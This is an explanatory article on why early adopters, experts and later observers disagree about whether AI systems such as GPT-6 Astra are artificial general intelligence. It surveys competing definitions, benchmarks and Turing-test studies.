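# How early adopters judge whether an AI system is artificial general intelligence, and why the judgement changes

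## What is being judged, and by whom

In September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman ended a presentation of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. Most people who use the term would accept that much, but they disagree about how broad the abilities must be, how good the system must be at each task, and which humans it has to match. One competent judge can therefore call a system AGI while another thinks it falls well short.

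When a new AI system is released, some of its first users tend to say that it is AGI, others deny it, and many revise their view within months. This happens partly because the term had no agreed definition when companies adopted it, and partly because two people with accounts for the same AI system may be using rather different products.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. He also guessed that real systems would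 resemble humans only roughly and would bypass human equivalence. This is close to what people now call an uneven profile, or jaggedness, where a system's abilities are far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others.

The phrase spread through Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who, by his own account in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, learned of Gubrud's paper only years afterwards. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and they thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

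The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to insult the builders of systems like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He was lukewarm about Legg's suggestion too, noting that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

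In their book, which Springer published in November 2006, Goertzel and Pennachin presented AGI as the name for a body of research that had lacked one. They chose the name to contrast this research with narrow systems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term caught on among colleagues who thought the field had shrunk to training computers for single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everybody else, although some of the supposedly frivolous work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

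For some years the AGI research community was small. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the first AGI workshop, held in Bethesda in 2006, showed him how many researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. Yearly conferences followed from 2008, and he kept them neutral between approaches. The field also left its central term open. In their introduction to a later volume, Wang and Goertzel wrote that the precise definition of AGI "is part of the subject matter of the AGI field". This position is defensible for a research community, since biologists also work without an agreed definition of life, but it is much less useful to anyone who wants to know whether a current product is AGI.

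Companies were interested in whether a system was AGI, or at least in using the term. An account published by SPE describes Demis Hassabis faltering before saying "AGI" on a San Francisco stage in August 2010. He founded the AI company DeepMind that year, with partners including Legg. OpenAI later wrote AGI into its charter. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, partly to fund the pursuit of AGI, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critical study of how expectations about AGI shape investment and policy. The general public encountered the term at about the same time. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had started to enter "the broader dialog" alongside the headlines about ChatGPT.

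George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that unfashionable researchers first rallied around the term AGI, and business leaders then took it over. He seems right about the scale of the change, but there were commercial motives in the early days too. Goertzel said in the Muehlhauser interview that a main goal of his early efforts was to make it easier to attract money or volunteers for his own projects. The AI Now Institute has since called AGI "purely a marketing term", a phrase that *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* quotes with approval.

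*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The first is the "Illusion of Consensus", in which people share the word and assume that they share the goal. The same illusion can affect verdicts, since two users who both announce "this is AGI" may be asserting different things.

### What a released system consists of

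People who try a new AI system are using both a model and a harness. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output, and the harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The same model can answer a question about yesterday's news if its harness includes a web search, but not without one. Musser notes that current language models can call on other computational modules to cover their weaknesses. It is unclear whether those modules should count as part of what is being judged, and a user who sees only a chat window has no particular reason to consider this.

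Price and usage limits also affect which abilities a user sees. Companies commonly let customers on more expensive plans send more requests, or have the model use more computation on each one. Someone who pays for the top plan and leaves the system working on a long task sees abilities that a person on a cheaper plan may never see.

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in an access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", Axios reported, while OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. So on the first day, few people outside the company could judge the model from experience. Others could judge it from OpenAI's own demonstrations, such as a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it booked a tennis court.

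Companies update models after release, sometimes under the same name, and replace them quickly. According to Gizmodo, Astra came out about a year after GPT-5 and about two months after the last update to GPT-5.6. A careful user who takes two months to decide whether a model is AGI may reach a verdict on one that the company has already replaced.

All this makes a change of verdict hard to interpret. If a user calls a system AGI in March and says in June that it isn't, the user may have adopted a stricter standard for AGI. The verdict could also have changed while the standard stayed the same, because more use exposed existing faults, the company changed the model, or the user moved to a cheaper plan.

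### Who early adopters are

The idea of an early adopter comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) set out a general theory of how new ideas and technologies spread. Rogers assumed that adoption dates follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, and he grouped people by how far from the average date they adopt. Innovators, about 2.5% of all eventual users, adopt more than two standard deviations before the average. Early adopters, the next 13.5%, adopt between one and two standard deviations before it. The rest are an early majority, a late majority and a group he called laggards.

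These percentages come from the shape of the curve and the choice of cutting points, not from counting AI users, and would be the same for hybrid maize or mobile phones. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at an elite college about when they had first used generative AI for academic work. Among current users, 31.2% had started in autumn 2024, 24.1% in spring 2024 and 19.8% in autumn 2023, which leaves about a quarter who had started earlier. That quarter is larger than Rogers's first two groups combined, but the comparison means little because the students were still adopting, while Rogers's shares refer to everyone who will ever adopt. Strictly, early adopters can be identified only once adoption has finished, which may never happen for a model that its maker replaces after a few months.

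A looser definition of "early adopter" is more useful for claims about AGI. Here it means someone who uses a new system soon after its release, before most people do, and whose opinion others hear. This definition includes the people Rogers called innovators. It applies to each release separately, so someone who has used ChatGPT since 2022 can still be a late adopter of Astra.

Early adopters are more interested in the technology than later users, more tolerant of faults, and more influential, and these differences bear on their verdicts. Tolerance probably favours a generous verdict, since a user who expects bugs will assume the next update will fix a foolish mistake. Interest could work either way, because enthusiasts may hope to see AGI but have usually tried several earlier models and are harder to impress than newcomers. Influence affects the reach of a verdict more than its content,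 as people hear that a system is or isn't AGI before they have used it. Companies add to that reach. For instance, OpenAI printed praise from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation next to its own claims on the launch page for Astra. The foundation runs a well-known series of AI tests and had tried the model before its release.

The earliest users are also not representative of any wider group. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, male students were 8.7 percentage points more likely than female students to have started using generative AI before the spring of 2023, and a gap persisted in every later period.

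### Three verdicts

The adopter verdict is what early adopters say about a system in its first days or weeks. The expert verdict is what researchers who study AI or intelligence say about it, whether or not they have used it much. The historical verdict is the view that prevails years later, when people know the system's limits and have seen its successors.

One person can contribute to more than one of these. Goertzel is an expert who was also an early user of Astra. Judging from his own use, he told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another researcher from the early AGI community, objected in the same article on different grounds, saying that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet to learn. More time with the product would not answer his objection, because it concerns how the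 system came to have its abilities. Adopters mostly judge what a system did for them, and for this reason alone some adopter and expert verdicts will differ even where both sides have the facts right.

Gizmodo quoted Brockman as saying at the launch that, in a couple of years, people will look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time". He may be right, but he was selling the system. People who look back will know more about it, but they will also judge it by the standards of their own day, which may have risen. If they decide it was not AGI, that does not prove that the first users misapplied the standards they had.

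### Three ways a judgement can be unstable

To say that judgements about AGI "do not hold" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

At any one time, people may disagree about whether a system is AGI, even if none of them has ever changed their mind. In September 2026, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, was arguing that AGI had arrived with the first large language models, while Bach denied that the newest ones qualified; Musser quotes both. A survey taken on a single day can detect this kind of disagreement.

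One person may change over time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that "I no longer think [AGI is] like a moment in time", as Scientific American reported, and added that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year. To establish changes like this across a population, researchers have to go back to the same people. Two surveys of different people will not do, because the mix of users shifts. Suppose that 100 people use a model in its first week and 60 of them call it AGI. Three months later another 900 have joined, of whom 180 call it AGI. The share has fallen from 60% to 24%, and not one person has changed their mind. (The figures are invented, but any product that enthusiasts reach first is open to the effect.)

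The same person may answer differently when the question changes. Somebody might say no to "Is this AGI?" and yes to "Can this do most of what an office worker does at a computer?" without contradiction, because the two questions are not equivalent. A headline that reports either answer as "users say AGI is here" or "users say it isn't" hides this difference. Researchers can test the effect of wording by randomly assigning different versions of the question to respondents and comparing the answers.

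In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) concluded that tests for full human-level AGI might be "relatively straightforward" and that measuring partial progress was the harder problem. One example of such a test was whether a robot could graduate from university. Full human-level AGI has since become hard to recognise too, because some systems do parts of a graduate's work superbly and other parts badly.

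### Who stands in for early adopters in the evidence

Few studies ask early adopters of a particular model whether it is AGI. Research on the early use of generative AI more often samples a group that is convenient to reach. Davis (2024) surveyed alumni of the business school INSEAD for *Early Adoption of Generative AI by Global Business Leaders*. Truong (2025) analysed the sentiment and emotion of tweets for *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, which leaves out people who use a tool without posting about it. Positive tweets about ChatGPT also don't show that their writers think it is AGI.

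The evidence on AGI judgements relies mainly on four groups as stand-ins for early adopters. Heavy users know a system well, but some of them started using it late. Developers who build on a model see its failures more often than most people do, usually through a harness they built themselves. Commentators are closest to early adopters in influence because they have an audience by definition, although those whose words survive tend to have said something striking. Members of the general public are the easiest to sample properly but the least like early adopters, and many of those polled about AGI have never used the system that started the argument.

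## Definitions of AGI and the verdicts they give

*2026: This is AGI* recounts that investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital asked leading AI researchers some years ago how they defined AGI. The researchers answered that each had their own definition, "but we'll know it when we see it". Recognising AGI this way works only if people's definitions agree about the systems that companies actually build. They would agree that a pocket calculator is not AGI and that a machine that equalled humans at everything is. But current systems have very uneven abilities, so whether one counts as AGI often depends on the definition.

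### Where definitions differ

A definition of AGI has to specify which tasks count. Some people count only paid work, while others include any mental task that ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a film. The definition also has to specify who the system is compared with, because a legal memo that few adults could have written may still look poor to a lawyer.

The verdict also depends on how a definition combines results across tasks. A system can have a high average and still fail at something every adult can do, so it matters whether strengths may make up for weaknesses. Reliability raises a similar problem within a single task. A system that repairs a program in three attempts out of ten can do the repair in a sense, but few employers would let it do the job unsupervised.

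Some definitions require a system to keep learning after its release. Language models mostly stop learning when their training ends, and a chatbot that seems to remember its user is usually reading notes saved by the software around it. People can reasonably disagree about whether these notes count as memory. Other definitions require autonomy, which can mean anything from a system working for hours without help to choosing its own goals.

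Definitions also differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, once proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was to cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats physical skill as making a system more general but doesn't require it. The paper also leaves inner workings out of its definition, so a system could be AGI without being conscious or thinking as humans do. Many of the fiercest disputes about AGI are over whether inner workings should count.

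### AGI as the ability to do jobs

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To show that a system met this definition, someone would have to list the work that has economic value, find that the system did more than half of it better than people, and check that it needed little supervision. Brilliant conversation or a gold medal in mathematics would not be enough.

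The Charter contains no rule for counting work. Suppose a system does 60% of the tasks in every occupation better than people now do, but cannot do any occupation in full. It outperforms humans at most work if one counts tasks, but at none if one counts whole jobs. "Humans" is equally vague, because the average bookkeeper is easier to outperform than the one a careful firm would hire.

Morris and colleagues also argue that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined market value. They add that a test of economic value seems to require deployment, but a system that could practise medicine would earn nothing where the law forbids it. They would accept proof that the system could do the work. They doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but the wording of its definition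 could easily cover plumbing. These ambiguities became legally important once OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft referred to AGI.

Sequoia Capital offered a much looser definition in January 2026: "AGI is the ability to figure things out." The firm said its definition was functional and that, as investors, it had no authority to give a technical one. It named three ingredients: baseline knowledge, which a model gets from training; reasoning, which comes from extra computation while the model answers; and iteration, where a system tries something, notices that it has failed and tries something else. Sequoia thought that coding agents had supplied iteration only in the preceding few weeks.

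Its main example is a founder who asks an AI agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, finds little useful information in job titles, and turns to recordings of conference talks. It checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter and looks for signs that they might be ready to leave their jobs. After 31 minutes it has one name and a draft email. The founder and the agent are anonymous, and the story stops before the candidate replies, so readers cannot tell whether she was a good choice.

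This definition is close to how an early adopter might judge a system, from one impressive piece of work, but it sets no comparison group, range of tasks or acceptable failure rate. Sequoia conceded that agents still make things up, lose track of their work and confidently pursue the wrong approach, and guessed they could work reliably for about 30 minutes. Someone can accept all of that and still say that AGI is here, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against the claim.

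### AGI as a range of abilities

Morris and colleagues defined levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human over most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison group depends on the task. For English writing, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023, they placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level. They thought Competent AGI best matched many earlier ideas of AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's Charter corresponded more closely to Exceptional.

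Two people can therefore agree on a system's level and still disagree on whether to call it AGI. Morris and colleagues also did not set a pass mark for the levels, though they expected that a system would need to pass a very high percentage of tasks, probably not all. They wrote that to show a system is not AGI at some level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. If a single such task is enough, the rule about "most tasks" has little effect.

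"Levels of AGI" rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle, but said it might be only Competent in practice because most people could not write prompts that got the best results from it. A skilled early adopter and an ordinary later user might therefore place the same system at different levels, and both could be right about what they saw.

The September 2025 version of the paper renamed the fourth level, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper with some of the same authors, made a larger change. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, memory and social cognition. It proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, then plotting where each system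 falls among those adults in each faculty.

The new comparison group lowers the bar in specialised fields, because a median adult with a school diploma is easier to match than a median skilled worker on that worker's own tasks. The profile raises the bar elsewhere, because Burnell and colleagues do not let a strong score in one faculty hide a weak score in another. They expect a system below the median in even one of the ten faculties to struggle with some real-world tasks. They too set no pass mark. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, since no sample of tasks captures everything humans can do.

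*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built with factor analysis, which finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each of ten areas is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

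| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

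Each area's points are divided among narrower abilities. Retrieval, for example, has six points for producing ideas fluently and four for avoiding false statements. Both models scored four for fluency and zero for avoiding false statements. They also scored zero on memory storage, where typical questions require the system to summarise the ending of a draft novel it saw yesterday or recall the plot of a film from last weekend.

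Pasting in long documents can disguise this weakness, because the model then behaves as if it remembered what they contain. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest of the system. Under their approach, a chatbot that keeps good notes could score higher for memory.

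*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, finds that the scorer must also choose the weights, how to adapt human tests and how to combine scores. It notes that the definition leaves unclear whether performance in response to prompts is enough. The choice of areas is also open to question. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen that includes touch and smell.

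Hendrycks and colleagues admit much of this. They say that other weights would be reasonable, that people can issue their own estimates, and that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with one that penalises uneven scores. One such average is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would score no better than GPT-4.

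A total of 100 is also harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastering all ten areas. Many university graduates would presumably lose points for rhythm or mental rotation, so a critic could fairly object that the standard is higher for a machine than for the people it is supposed to match.

### AGI as the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system uses what it already knows and what it experiences to acquire new skills. He argued that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce it at almost any task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge.

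In a simplified form of his formula, each task on which a system reaches a given level of skill contributes

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

and one averages these contributions over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the extent to which the task differs from what the system has already met. Suppose that two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent.

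On this view, AGI would be a system that learns unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. The best evidence would be success at new kinds of task that its makers could not have prepared it for, which is what Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure. A day of excellent answers to ordinary questions is weak evidence, because the model may have trained on thousands of similar questions. Early adopters usually can't check, because AI companies rarely publish their training data.

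### The argument that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, that current language models already have general intelligence. Chen and Danks are philosophers, Belkin is a computer scientist and Bergen is a linguist. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either.

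Chen and colleagues admit that there is no "bright line" test. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes their commentary at length, they say that we can recognise clear cases without exact boundaries. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates. We judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way.

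Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the commentary's three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. According to the commentary, the best models have reached the first two tiers, and the third is irrelevant because few humans reach it.

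The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous that behaviour cannot define intelligence. In principle, a gigantic look-up table could store a good reply to every possible input, and nobody would call it intelligent. He also denies that treating humans differently is bias, because knowing that an unaided human wrote an answer is evidence about how it was produced. The table shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence, but good output could still be good evidence of it, because nobody could build a table that large. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system of practical size can produce good output, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

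Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, that the comparison between humans and models is lopsided. We do not fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, which he thinks is sufficient to explain what they do. Chen and colleagues had already dismissed views that predict machines will fail just beyond whatever they have achieved so far. That seems fair against someone who once said that prediction could never solve a hard problem, but Vannacci makes no such forecast. His claim that the explanation is sufficient is weaker. A complete account of neurons would presumably explain human behaviour too, but few people would conclude from it that humans are not intelligent.

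In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the whole argument to functionalism, the theory that a mind consists in what a system does, not what it is made of. The philosopher Edward Feser rejects this theory. He argued in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013) that thought has a definite content which no physical process could have by itself. An adding machine's behaviour fits addition, but it fits equally well another function that differs from addition only for numbers nobody has tried. If he is right, no output could show that a machine thinks. Human thought would also not be wholly physical, which many readers will find harder to accept than the claim about machines.

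Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus rely more on evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of another reply in *Nature*. They say that companies train models for benchmarks, so good scores are weak evidence of how a model copes with novelty. They describe an experiment in which humans and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same classifications. When the evidence was thin, however, the humans tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years.

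The news experiment is the strongest evidence here because it shows a difference in behaviour that a user might miss by looking only at final answers. The productivity estimate is much weaker, since firms can take years to reorganise around a technology that already works. Chen and colleagues answer such objections by arguing that no single test is decisive but the evidence accumulates. Combining tests strengthens the case only if they do not all share the same flaw.

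Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations. But early definitions varied more than this. Gubrud's original definition already included the ability to replace people at work. Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is almost the same as the definition in *Nature*.

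Several other objections concern things that current models lack, such as the ability to form independent goals. Chen and colleagues concede this, but reply that intelligence does not require autonomy. They give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which they say would be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, responded that general intelligence at least plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations, and that an example of an intelligent oracle does not show otherwise. The concession would be serious under OpenAI's Charter, whose definition of AGI requires high autonomy.

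The authors answer the objection that models have no bodies by saying that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story pointed out that their definition refers to what humans can do. The alien might be intelligent without being able to do almost all human cognitive tasks, particularly if controlling a body is one of them. The authors can reply that movement is not a cognitive task, and most current definitions of AGI also exclude it, but this is a choice of definition rather than a discovery about intelligence.

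They reply to the objection about false statements that humans also have false memories and assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi answered that models make different kinds of mistakes from humans, and another commenter added that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge ends. On learning, they say that a chess master who needed ten years to become one is as good as one who needed a single year. This is true of chess, but Chollet would say that it misses the point, because the faster learner will probably also be better at the next game.

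A different problem, noted in the blog reply *Turing cycles* (2026), is that the piece it answers slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The case for general intelligence is fairly strong, since current models do a remarkable range of things that used to require a person. But it does not follow that the models satisfy the Charter or would get 100 points from Hendrycks and colleagues. It is also somewhat unclear which thing has the intelligence. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) asked why GPT-4 and GPT-5, or two conversations with the same model, should count as one mind or as two, and argued that the boundaries come from the companies that sell the products.

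### Three rules for the same scores

People can still disagree about whether a system is AGI when nearly all of these uncertainties are removed. Suppose a hypothetical system takes perfect tests in ten areas, where 100 is the level of a well-educated adult, and scores 95, 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 75, 60, 40 and 0. Three judges each have a rule for what counts as AGI.

- Anna requires a mean of at least 70. The scores add up to 710, so the mean is 71 and the system passes.
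- Ben requires at least 60 in eight areas. The system has exactly eight such scores and passes.
- Carla requires at least 50 in every area. The system fails because of the 40 and the 0.

All three judges accept every score and know the same facts about the system. They would make the same predictions about how it will perform and give a customer the same advice about where to use it. If Carla thought the 0 should be a 55, more testing could help, but she doesn't.

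Each rule can be defended. Anna may think that strengths can compensate for weaknesses, as when a poor speller uses a good vocabulary to avoid difficult words. Ben allows for a couple of serious gaps, since most people have some. Carla could cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Small changes within a rule can also change the verdict. If Anna raises the weight of the area where the system scored zero from 10% to 12% and divides the rest equally among the other areas, the mean drops to 69.4 and she changes her verdict, even though the system is the same.

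### Whether agreement would settle the matter

The three judges could agree on a rule, as examiners do when they set a pass mark. A company that needs an assistant to remember clients for months, for example, has good reason to choose Carla's rule. But such an agreement settles what to do only for a particular purpose, and people with other purposes would have no reason to accept it. People could keep all three rules under different names, but they would probably still argue over which one deserved the name "AGI", because money and prestige go with it.

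The philosopher W. B. Gallie described such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). His examples included art and democracy, and he thought that using these concepts properly involves endless dispute about how they should be used. He imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best, not the one with the most points. Each team excels at a different quality, such as speed or control, and its supporters sincerely regard it as the true champion. The supporters keep arguing even though everybody knows the facts of every match.

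For Gallie, an essentially contested concept describes a valued achievement with several parts. People can rank those parts differently and may revise them as circumstances change. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and all sides refer back to a shared exemplar. AGI fits most of this well, with human intelligence as the exemplar. Even definitions that look neutral involve a ranking of what matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) places "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, among accounts that begin with seemingly neutral aims such as a common language, yet "Levels of AGI" itself says that the tasks should be ones that people value.

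Gallie also required that continued rivalry plausibly sustain or improve the original achievement, as competition between schools of painting might improve art. Arguments over the word "AGI" probably don't do this for intelligence. The term is also new and partly technical, so researchers are freer to stipulate its meaning than they would be with "democracy". Gallie helps explain why supporters of different rules keep arguing, but he doesn't prove that they must.

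Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that researchers stop using AGI as a target and pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. Specific goals would also improve verdicts on new systems, because users can check the answer to a question such as "Can it remember a client for six months?" The unifying goal seems no easier to define than AGI, as people disagree at least as much about what benefits human beings. And researchers cannot end the use of the term by themselves while companies keep announcing that they have built AGI.

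A defender of the term can reply that many words are vague but still have clear cases. Some men are clearly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. Chen and colleagues make essentially this reply, and it works against anyone who claims that "AGI" means nothing. If we multiply the area scores in the table by ten, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both fail all three of the judges' rules, while a system with 100 in every area passes them all, so people who hold different rules can agree on these cases.

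The reply is less helpful for uneven profiles. Baldness depends mainly on one quantity, so a man who loses hair can only get closer to being bald. But a new model may be better at mathematics and less reliable than the previous one, and people can then disagree even about whether it is closer to AGI. The human exemplar doesn't resolve this. David Duffy remarked on Daily Nous that Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, doesn't stop people from being generally intelligent. If he is right, a score of zero for long-term memory doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, only that it falls short of a well-educated adult.

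## Tests, contracts and forecasting questions that must answer yes or no

Some people have tried to avoid these arguments by writing down in advance what will count as AGI. A test with a pass mark, a contract clause or a bet must produce a yes or no, whatever anyone thinks of the system at the time. Such rules remove some personal judgement, but much remains, because someone still has to choose the judges, interpret the wording or decide to run the test. People who dislike the result can also say that the rule was a bad one.

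### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, a human and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing set no strict pass mark. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports that later writers have often let a machine pass if no more than about two-thirds of judges identify it.

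In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used a harder standard, under which judges must do no better than chance. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games of up to five minutes, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The final analysis covered 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

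Some models got a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others were also told to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

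| System | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Over both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games, so judges picked it as the human far more often than the real person. Which other systems passed depends on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen passed a model unless its win rate was significantly below 50%, and both models with personas passed in both groups. But this rule is easier to satisfy with fewer games. GPT-4.5 without a persona passed on Prolific with 32 wins in 76 games, but would have failed with the same win rate over twice as many games. Under the older two-thirds rule, GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed overall even without a persona, because judges identified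 them correctly less than two-thirds of the time (64% and 62%).

Rahimov and colleagues think these judges were too easy to fool. They point out that almost a quarter of judges failed to spot ELIZA, that nobody earned a bonus for a right answer, and that people kept switching between the two roles. They also ran an experiment with a very small Llama model told to act human. After chatting with a single partner for two minutes, 18 of 41 people correctly said whether it was an AI. In a five-minute version with two partners, a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for success, 22 of 31 were right.

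This supports the idea that the set-up matters, but we can't tell from it which of the changes made the difference. The two results also aren't on the same scale, because the single partner in the first version was always an AI. A suspicious judge who always answered "AI" would have scored 100% in that version and done no better than chance in the second. To address the concern about time, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Models could pass at that length too, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

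The judges' behaviour helps to explain why few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was AGI. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited their partner's writing style, such as a typo, and some could only say that it felt right. The persona also doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it any better at mathematics or planning. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

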